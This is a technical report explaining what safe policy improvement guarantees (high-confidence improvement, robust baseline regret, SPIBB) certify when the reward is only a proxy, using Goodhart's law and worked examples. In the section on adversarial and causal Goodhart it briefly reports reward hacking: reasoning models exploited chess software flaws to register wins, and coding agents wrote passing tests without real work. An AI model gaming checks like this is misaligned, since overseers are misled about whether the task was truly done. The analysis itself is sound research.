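# What safe policy improvement guarantees certify when the reward is only a proxy

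## Baseline policies, proxy rewards and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. The methods start with a decision rule that someone already trusts, usually the one in use, and records of its performance. They search for a better rule and propose one only if the records support, at a stated confidence level, that it will do at least as well as the old one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a performance floor and an error rate, and the probability that their algorithm returns a rule that falls below the floor is at most that error rate. They tested the algorithm on digital marketing data, among other things, and *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) still used two versions of it as benchmarks.

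Suppose a method of this kind certifies, with 95% confidence, that a new policy beats the current one on the recorded reward. How much this shows about the real objective depends on how well the recorded reward tracks it. The recorded reward is a number someone could measure or write down, such as clicks or test scores. It may track what people want closely, loosely, or only until someone starts optimizing for it.

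### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the decision-maker takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a next state with a probability depending only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state.

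The return of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In the form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, it is

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of a reward now. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only rescales the sum, so that a policy earning a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

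The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with the same discounting. Its entries add up to one, so it is a probability distribution over situations and choices. Substituting it into the definition of return gives an identity on which much of the theory rests:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

The return is an average of the reward $R$, weighted by the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$. The policy affects the return only through these weights, and replacing one reward function with another changes only the values being averaged.

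*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometric view of the same thing. When there are finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in that space, and the best policy for it is the corner farthest in that direction. If the direction turns slightly, the best corner may stay the same or jump to a quite different one. So a small error in the reward can do no harm, or it can change the optimal behaviour completely.

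### The trusted policy and the two rewards

The baseline policy is the trusted policy against which a new one is judged. It is normally the policy already in use, in which case it also generated the data. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the "base policy", and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call it the "reference policy". Both groups define reward hacking as optimising a plausible proxy and ending up with a lower true return than the baseline's. A policy that merely earns less than the best possible true return may just be mediocre.

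That definition needs two reward functions. The method optimises the proxy reward $\tilde R$, which somebody specified, learned or recorded. The true reward $R$ expresses the real objective, but nobody observes it in full. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large language models build the proxy from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers.

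Proxies are also common outside machine learning. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list clicks as a proxy for what users like, students' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. They also describe researchers who searched electronic health records for factors that predict a stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records held billing codes, which exist only for people who went to a doctor and got tested, so the model had mostly learned to identify heavy users of health care.

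Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some ordinary range of behaviour and choose a proxy that works within it. In one of their test cases, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so the proxy is a sensible choice. It becomes unreliable when a policy leaves the range of behaviour the designer had in mind.

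### Three headlines

For example, a news site can put one of three headlines over a story: a plain one, an informative one, or a misleading one that promises something the story does not contain. The proxy reward is the average number of clicks per visit, and the true reward is the value to the reader.

| Headline | How often the baseline shows it | Proxy reward (clicks) | True reward (value to the reader) |
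|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Informative | 48% | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading | 2% | 2 | −1 |

There is only one state and one decision, so the occupancy measure is the list of percentages. The baseline's proxy return is 0.48 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.52, and its true return is 0.48 × 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.46. The two returns are close, and clicks and value mostly rise together under the baseline.

Two new policies can be compared with the baseline. Always showing Informative scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, which is better than the baseline on both. Always showing Misleading scores 2 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward. Both policies beat the baseline on clicks, so a certificate of improvement in clicks would be correct for either. A method that maximises clicks picks Misleading, which gains 1.48 on the proxy and loses 1.46 on the true reward relative to the baseline.

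### Four ways for a proxy to fail

This kind of failure is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s several central banks began targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart described the pattern in 1975. The popular version of the law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

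Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and trained policies on the proxy with increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell as the pressure grew. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often the effect occurs with carefully chosen proxies, but it suggests that the effect does not require unusual conditions.

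"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the standard division in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can see only a metric $M$, and so keeps the options where $M$ is high.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in that score. In the simplest model, the metric is the goal plus random noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so an option with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and positive noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and gets fairly good players who are worse than expected from their height.

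When the goal $G$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected goal rises with the proxy score at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(G) / (\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$, a formula given in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If both have mean zero and equal variance, a proxy score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2, and a score of 8 implies 4. The proxy overstates the expected true value by a factor of two, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value.

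For that reason, some readers doubt that this form belongs on the list. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an early version of the scheme, favours keeping the name for things going unexpectedly wrong and treats the regressional kind as the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation. One reason not to dismiss it here is that its mildness depends on the noise being well behaved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are less rare than enormous successes, then proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

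Safe policy improvement also compares the selected policy with a baseline whose true value may be known from long experience. In the equal-variance case, suppose the baseline has a known true value of 3 and a proxy score of 3. A candidate with a proxy score of 4 looks better by 1, but its expected true value is 2, so switching to it lowers the true value by 1 on average.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation reaches situations where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The formula fitted to the ordinary range may be too simple, because the missing terms were too small to notice there. Or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models. If longer answers were always better in the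 training data, a learned reward will give higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

The three headlines fit the second route. True value equals clicks for scores up to 1, and clicks minus 3 for scores above 1. The baseline shows the misleading headline on only 2% of visits, so the drop of 3 barely affects its averages.

Gao and colleagues also have evidence that the extremal form matters in practice. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels as proxies. When they optimised language models against the proxies, the "true" score first rose and then fell. Regressional error with normal noise cannot produce a fall, and they attributed most of the fall to the extremal form.

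In **causal Goodhart**, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but intervening to raise the proxy does not raise the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example that carrying an umbrella will not make it rain. On the news site, a good story might bring both clicks and satisfied readers, but splitting each story over five pages would multiply the clicks without making any story better. The regressional and extremal forms can arise just from selecting among existing options, whereas the causal form requires someone to act on the system. Deploying a new policy is such an act, so even complete records of what happened under the old policy may mislead about the new one.

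*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a current example from software. Unit tests, short programs that check other programs, tend to accompany correct code because careful development produces both. A coding agent asked to add tests can write passing ones without that care. The paper uses the other labels more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant do, counting any correlation that weakens under optimisation as regressional. Under their original definition, the regressional shortfall can appear even if the correlation does not weaken.

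In **adversarial Goodhart**, an agent with other aims manipulates the proxy. The traditional example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. People also manipulate click counts, and Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces for fake reviews and followers. The system being trained can also manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David cite reasoning models that, when told to beat a strong chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

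Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the forms tend to appear in a rough order, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a proxy that has worked well under weak optimisation has been tested mainly against the mildest form.

### Two sources of regressional error

The "noise" in the regressional model can enter at two places, and for safe policy improvement the difference is decisive. A method working from records never sees a policy's proxy return $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ directly. It computes an estimate $\hat J(\pi, \tilde R)$ from a finite number of observations. The gap between that estimate and the policy's true return then splits into two parts:

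$$\hat J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi, R) = \underbrace{\hat J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi, \tilde R)}_{\text{noise in the estimate}} + \underbrace{J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi, R)}_{\text{error in the proxy}}.$$

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies for which either part is large. The noise comes from limited data. If the site has logged 1,000 visits, the misleading headline appeared in about 20 of them, and the average click count over 20 visits could be far from the true average. Choosing a policy because its estimate is high by chance is overfitting. Gao and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and Hoang both treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

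The proxy's error would remain even if the log were infinite. Because return is a weighted average of rewards, this error equals the average of $\tilde R - R$ under the policy's own occupancy measure. Clicks overstate the value of the misleading headline by 3 and are accurate for the other two. The baseline shows the misleading headline 2% of the time, so its error is 2% of 3, or 0.06, which is the difference between its proxy return of 0.52 and its true return of 0.46. A policy that always shows that headline has an error of 3. A million more visits would give a very precise estimate of the headline's click score of 2, but the log would still contain no information about its true value of −1.

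Maier and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning in general, between error from finite data and misspecification of the objective. Misspecification can have more than one layer. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the large reward model defined the true reward, so the only proxy error was the gap between the small models and the large model's labels. When people give the labels, as Gao and colleagues point out, there is also a gap between the labels and what those people intended, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do what was asked.

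## What safe policy improvement methods guarantee

Safe policy improvement methods address the noise in estimating a policy's return from limited data. High-confidence policy improvement tests a candidate policy on data not used to choose it. Robust baseline regret searches for a policy that beats the baseline in every model of the world that fits the data. Baseline bootstrapping copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Each method has a theorem, and the theorems differ in what is random, where the worst case applies and what is assumed.

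### High-confidence policy improvement

This method works from trajectories. A trajectory is a complete run of states, actions and rewards, such as one customer's visits to a website. Thomas and colleagues rescale the return of every trajectory so that it lies between 0 and 1. Given the user's performance floor $\rho_-$ and error rate $\delta$, often 5%, the algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "no solution found". With $J$ in the rescaled units, the algorithm counts as safe if

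$$\Pr\big(\text{it returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } J(\pi,\tilde R) < \rho_-\big) \le \delta.$$

A safe algorithm may assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, possibly one whose states the decision-maker sees only in part.

Nobody has run the new policy yet, so evidence about its return has to come from records of other policies. Importance sampling gets this evidence by giving each recorded trajectory more or less weight, depending on how likely the new policy was to produce it. If a policy $\pi_b$ generated the trajectory and $G$ is its rescaled return, the importance-weighted return for a new policy $\pi$ is

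$$X = G \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose a trajectory has two steps, and at each step the old policy took the recorded action with probability 0.5 while the new policy would take it with probability 0.9. The trajectory then gets a weight of (0.9 / 0.5)² = 3.24. If the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one takes, the average of $X$ converges to the new policy's return as the number of trajectories grows.

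A trajectory's weight is a product of one factor per step, so a few trajectories can get enormous weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured this on mountain car, a standard test problem. In 100,000 trajectories, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over two billion. Many standard confidence bounds depend on that largest possible value. One of them gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the new policy's return, which is useless because the return cannot fall below 0.

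Their solution is to cap every weighted return at some threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for $n$ trajectories, $\bar Y$ their mean and $V$ their sample variance, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) \;\ge\; \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

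A high cap increases the penalty from the last term, and a low cap discards real return. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound. In the mountain car data, the best cap was around 100, which made the last term less than 0.01, and the 95% lower bound was 0.154.

The new policy may also take actions that the old one never took, in which case the records contain no trajectories with those actions. Leaving these trajectories out in effect gives them the lowest possible return. Because rescaled returns are never negative, this can only lower the expected value of the estimate, and Thomas and colleagues prove that the bound stays valid.

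The algorithm puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set. It uses the training set to look for the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass the test. To guard against overfitting, it then computes the lower bound for that single candidate on the test set. If the bound reaches the floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

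In this guarantee, the data and the output are random, while the floor, the error rate, the environment and the policies that generated the data are fixed. The confidence bound is worst-case because it must hold for any distribution of returns, however skewed.

With a safe algorithm, the user can say with 95% confidence that it will return either a policy that meets the floor or no policy. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation on the same methods, warns that this does not mean a returned policy meets the floor with 95% confidence. Suppose the floor is so high that no policy can reach it, and an algorithm returns "no solution found" 95% of the time and a random policy otherwise. The algorithm is safe by the definition because it returns a bad policy at most 5% of the time, but every policy it returns is bad. A company that applied such a method to 1,000 problems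 with no possible improvement could get up to about 50 proposed policies, none of which would be an improvement.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's return. If that estimate is too low, a policy can exceed the floor and still be worse than the initial policy.

### Safe and semi-safe versions

The capped bound makes no false assumptions, but it is very cautious. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer two less cautious versions, which they call semi-safe because each relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true. One uses Student's t-test, which treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The other uses the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded data and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their averages.

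Thomas and colleagues compared the capped bound, the t-test and the bootstrap on a skewed distribution with a known mean, using each to compute a 95% lower bound in 100,000 trials. The capped bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. In the dissertation's larger repeat of this test, the bootstrap's error rate was somewhat above 5%. A semi-safe method can therefore exceed the stated error rate, although Thomas and colleagues note that medical researchers routinely rely on the same bootstrap.

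The three versions need very different amounts of data. On mountain car, the safe version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when it also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. In repeated use, the bootstrap version certified improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. With 5,000, all three versions found an optimal policy.

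A second study used a four-by-four grid in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches the opposite corner. In the dissertation's version of the study, Thomas started from a hand-tuned policy with a rescaled return of 0.22. With 50 trajectories, only a bootstrap version of the method that limited the size of the change altered the policy, but with 700, all the versions improved it.

### What the marketing study measured

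Thomas and colleagues describe the third study's task, online advertising, as a real-world problem, but the policies ran in a simulator that Adobe Research had fitted to data from a Fortune 20 company's website. According to the dissertation, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement on each of up to ten visits, using ten numbers that summarised the user. The reward was 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise.

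The guarantee therefore covered clicks. Thomas calls the expected total per user "lifetime value", but it doesn't measure purchases or whether people were glad they had clicked. In one analysis, the current policy got a click on 0.432% of visits and a new policy on about 0.496%. Using 100,000 trajectories, the safe method showed with 95% confidence that the new policy's rate was at least 0.447%, which is a correct and useful finding about the proxy reward.

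An earlier study on another company's data, also with clicks as the reward, shows that a certificate may establish little improvement. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. After two million trajectories, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, barely above the current policy's rate. Thomas and colleagues remark that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. They collected three million more trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803.

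In the three studies in the policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues observed error rates well under the permitted 5%. They found no errors on the grid or in marketing, and an error rate below 0.6% on mountain car. The marketing result comes from only ten trials, though, and ten trials without an error would happen about 60% of the time even if the true error rate were 5%.

The proof also does not fully cover the variant that produced these error rates. Thomas and colleagues use an algorithm called Daedalus to make repeated improvements, rerunning the test each time new data arrive. The strict version discards its test data whenever it adopts a new policy, but the version in the experiments keeps them, so old test data can influence which policies are tested later. Thomas and colleagues expect this effect to be small compared with how conservative the capped bound is, and the low error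 rates are consistent with that.

Repetition weakens the guarantee even for the strict version. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$, capped at 1, in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. An advertiser who updates the policy weekly with $\delta = 5\%$ has no overall guarantee after 20 weeks, although the guarantee for each week still holds. The corrected bound may be looser than necessary. If the rounds were independent, the probability after 20 weeks would be at most 64%, but the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the 64% bound applies.

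### Robust baseline regret

Importance sampling never builds a model of the environment. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, do build one. From the data they estimate the probability of each next state after each state and action, and they calculate how wrong the estimate could be. For a pair $(s,a)$ that the data contain $N(s,a)$ times, in a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the error allowance is

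$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \ln \frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

This allowance limits the sum of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities, a sum that can never exceed 2. In a problem with ten states and two actions, 100 observations of a state-action pair give an allowance of about 0.51 at $\delta = 5\%$. The set $\Xi$ consists of all transition models within these allowances, and it contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$.

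Let $J_\xi(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ when the world follows model $\xi$, this time without the factor $(1-\gamma)$. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\; \big(J_\xi(\pi) - J_\xi(\pi_b)\big).$$

For each policy, the inner step finds the model in the set for which the policy's advantage over the baseline is smallest. The baseline's advantage over itself is always 0, so the best policy's smallest advantage is at least 0. If the true model is in the set, that policy does at least as well as the baseline in the real environment.

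The only probability involved is the chance that the data produce a set of models that excludes the true one. Once the set is fixed, the method assigns no probabilities to the models in it, and the policy must meet the guarantee under the least favourable one.

In this formula, the same model $\xi$ determines both returns. The more common approach computes a pessimistic return for the new policy and an optimistic one for the baseline, and accepts the new policy only if the pessimistic figure is higher. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through a state whose uncertain outcome is worth either 10 or −10. The new policy behaves the same way there but earns one extra point elsewhere, so its total is 11 or −9, while the baseline's is 10 or −10. The common approach compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by exactly 1 in either case. The same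 test would reject an exact copy of the baseline, because it would compare −10 with 10.

Comparing within one model can also make it worthwhile to choose actions at random. In another of their examples, only two models are possible, and a policy has to choose between actions A and B in the first state. These are the total rewards, assuming the best choice at the one later decision:

| | Under model 1 | Under model 2 |
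|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action A | 3 | 1 |
| Action B | 2 | 2 |
| A or B with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Action A beats the baseline by 1 under model 1 and ties with it under model 2. Action B ties with the baseline under model 1 and beats it by 1 under model 2. Neither action guarantees a gain, because each only ties under one of the models. A policy that picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise gains $p$ under model 1 and $1-p$ under model 2. The smaller of these gains is greatest at $p = 1/2$, where the policy gains 1/2 whichever model is true. This gain is an average over the policy's random choices, so on a single run it may be 0 or 1.

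Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the problem's size unless P = NP. Even finding the worst model for a single given policy is NP-hard. When only one policy's return matters, an algorithm can find the worst model state by state. When the new policy is compared with a baseline, a change to the model that lowers the new policy's return may also lower the baseline's, so the choices in different states depend on each other. The proof encodes logical satisfiability problems in these choices.

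The problem becomes easy if the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues base a practical algorithm on this case, setting the error allowance to zero for every action the baseline takes. In a simulation of customers using an online system, this algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, whereas a policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could do much worse than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most cases when trading energy with a battery, where the battery's physics were known and only the price movements were uncertain.

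However, the shortcut keeps the formal guarantee only if the assumption behind it is true. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that if the baseline takes every action with nonzero probability, the shortcut removes all the error allowances. Using it then amounts to trusting the estimated model.

Petrik and colleagues assume that "the true reward" is known, meaning the reward function of the decision process, which this report calls the proxy reward. They say the method extends easily to a reward estimated from data. But every model in $\Xi$ has the same reward function, so the worst case accounts for uncertainty about how the world responds to an action, but not about how to value the result.

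### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation with a simple rule. They count how often each pair of state and action appears in the data and set a threshold $N_\wedge$. For any pair with a count below the threshold, the new policy has to copy the baseline's probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{whenever } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

The algorithm redistributes the remaining probability by finding the best allowed policy in the estimated model. The method is called SPIBB, for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap.

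They illustrate the rule with four actions in one state, two of them rare in the data:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | no | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but the estimate rests on little data, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 20%. The actions with adequate data have a combined probability of 70%, and SPIBB gives all of it to action 3. In the looser variant, the policy may take a rare action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. This variant did better in most of the experiments, though the safety theorem does not cover it.

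For the main version, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's return in the real environment is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\pi_b)\big).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value a return can have, and $\hat M$ is the model estimated from the data. The first term allows for estimation error, and the bracket is the gain $\hat M$ predicts. If the predicted gain exceeds the error term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem certifies a real improvement. Otherwise it certifies only a limit on the loss.

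That limit is very loose at realistic thresholds. The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a five-by-five grid with four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 5\%$, the error term is about 128 times $V_{\max}$, although the values of two policies can't differ by more than twice $V_{\max}$. Returns on this grid lie between 0 and 1, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy earns 0.6. The threshold would have to be about eight million observations per pair for a predicted gain of 0.2 to exceed the error term. The theorem shows that the error shrinks as the threshold rises, but the support for using thresholds between 5 and 100 comes from experiments.

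Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treats the estimated model as accurate, beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that a single lucky outcome could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly below with low thresholds and only ten trajectories. On random problems with an already very good baseline, SPIBB was the only method compared whose worst runs Laroche and colleagues judged safe, though they counted a moderate loss there as consistent with the theorem's tolerance.

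A robust method that maximised the worst-case return, without comparing it with the baseline's, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe in the worst 1% of runs, but the best setting found for it was $\delta = 0.9$, which formally guarantees almost nothing.

The proof of the SPIBB theorem also requires that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues instead used data from a policy that acted at random, SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was not fully safe when the threshold was at most 10 and the dataset had at most 20 trajectories.

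Unlike Petrik and colleagues, they allow for error in the reward. Their set of plausible models includes every reward function $R'$ that satisfies

$$|R'(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)| \le e(s,a)\,R_{\max},$$

where $\hat R(s,a)$ is the average recorded reward for the pair and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. It would be easy to read this as protection against a wrong reward. But the allowance $e(s,a)$ depends only on how many observations there are, and it shrinks towards zero as they accumulate. It covers the difference between the average of the recorded rewards so far and their long-run average, not the error in the proxy.

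In this guarantee, the dataset is random, while the baseline, the threshold and the process that generates recorded rewards are fixed. The error allowances apply to every plausible model at once, but only for state-action pairs with enough data. For pairs with too little data, the new policy keeps the baseline's choices.

### Softer limits and deep learning

A threshold treats a pair with 19 observations quite differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for change. In every state the new policy has to satisfy

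$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)| \le \epsilon.$$

Changing the probability of an uncertain action uses more of the budget. Suppose a common action has an error allowance of 0.1 and a rare one has 0.5. Moving 0.1 of probability from the common action to the rare one uses 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.06 of the budget. Trust-region methods, which aim for steady improvement through small policy updates, also limit change, but their limit does not depend on how much data supports each action.

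Nadjahi and colleagues prove two theorems for this method, Soft-SPIBB. The stronger one limits the loss to $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, but it requires the new policy's choices in every state to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the estimated model. The other theorem instead assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next under the baseline.

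The published algorithms meet the stronger theorem's requirement only if they stop after one round of improvement. Later researchers showed that these algorithms are not provably safe, and they proposed a version that fixes the proof by enforcing the requirement throughout. In their tests, the corrected version performed almost as well as the original, which remained one of the best performers.

All of these theorems rely on counts of visits to individual states, which are impossible to obtain when a state is an image or a set of continuous measurements. Laroche and colleagues tested a neural network version on a simulated helicopter, using a measure of similarity between states instead of exact counts. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning produced policies much worse than the baseline. The neural network version improved on the baseline's average performance with any threshold of 1 or more,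 and on its performance in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of 8 or more. The count-based theorem does not extend to this approximation.

*Deep SPI* (2025) extends the theory further into deep learning with world models, which are learned simulators of the environment. It restricts each new policy to a neighbourhood of the current one and links the guarantee to how accurately the world model predicts transitions and rewards. These rewards are again the ones the environment supplies.

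### Shared premises and the limits of averages

The three main methods rest on similar premises, but they respond differently when the data do not cover what the new policy would do.

| Premise | High-confidence policy improvement | Robust baseline regret | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The process that produced the data stays the same after deployment | Same | Same |
| Support | Unseen actions get the lowest possible score | Rare pairs get a wide error allowance | Rare pairs copy the baseline |
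| Known baseline | Action probabilities of the policies that generated the data, plus a number for the floor | The baseline's choice in each state | The baseline's action probabilities, and data collected with the baseline |
| Correct reward | Takes the recorded reward as the goal | Takes the given reward function as the goal | Takes the long-run average of the recorded reward as the goal |

Stationarity is a strong assumption for websites and markets. Thomas and colleagues say that their guarantees become approximate when it fails, and that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. In the marketing case, a change in what users click on could invalidate a certificate even if the statistics were correct.

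Thomas was aware of the problem with the reward but, at the time of the dissertation, knew of no specific solution in the literature other than adjusting the reward by trial and error.

Even with the right reward, all three methods certify only average return. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the concern that a better average can hide harm to some people. Suppose a new treatment policy improves the outcome by 2 points for 90% of patients and worsens it by 10 points for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8 points, so a certificate of improvement would be correct. The worst-1% results of Laroche and colleagues do not address this harm, because they concern unlucky datasets, and the return in each run is still an average.

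A hospital could run a separate test for each group of patients, each with its own floor. This takes more data, and each extra test adds another chance of error. Separate tests also help only if the harmed patients share a recorded characteristic. Suppose the old policy would cure 50 of 100 patients and the new one 60. The new policy may cure the same 50 and ten more, leaving nobody worse off. But the 40 patients it fails to cure could also all be among the 50 whom the old policy would have cured. Each patient receives only one treatment, so without further assumptions no amount of outcome data can show which of these is closer to the truth.

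## Protection against errors of estimation

The guarantees solve one serious problem. Anyone who estimates the returns of many policies and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually overestimate its return. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, because choosing the maximum creates a bias.

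Suppose 100 policies all have a proxy return of 0.50, and an analyst estimates each return with an independent, normally distributed error and a standard error of 0.05. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard errors, so the highest estimate will be about 0.50 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.625. If the baseline also earns 0.50, the analyst will estimate a 25% improvement even though the selected policy's proxy return is no higher than the baseline's.

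Real differences between the options reduce the bias, but slowly. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had a standard error of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When neighbouring options differed by one standard error, the average shortfall was still 0.54, even though the analyst picked the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported this shortfall as 0.22 and corrected it in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

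Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a view of how much the options are likely to differ and pulls each estimate towards the expected average. Someone who knew that the 100 policies hardly differ would pull an estimate of 0.625 back almost to 0.50. This works if the starting view is accurate. Safe policy improvement methods don't need a starting view to remove the bias.

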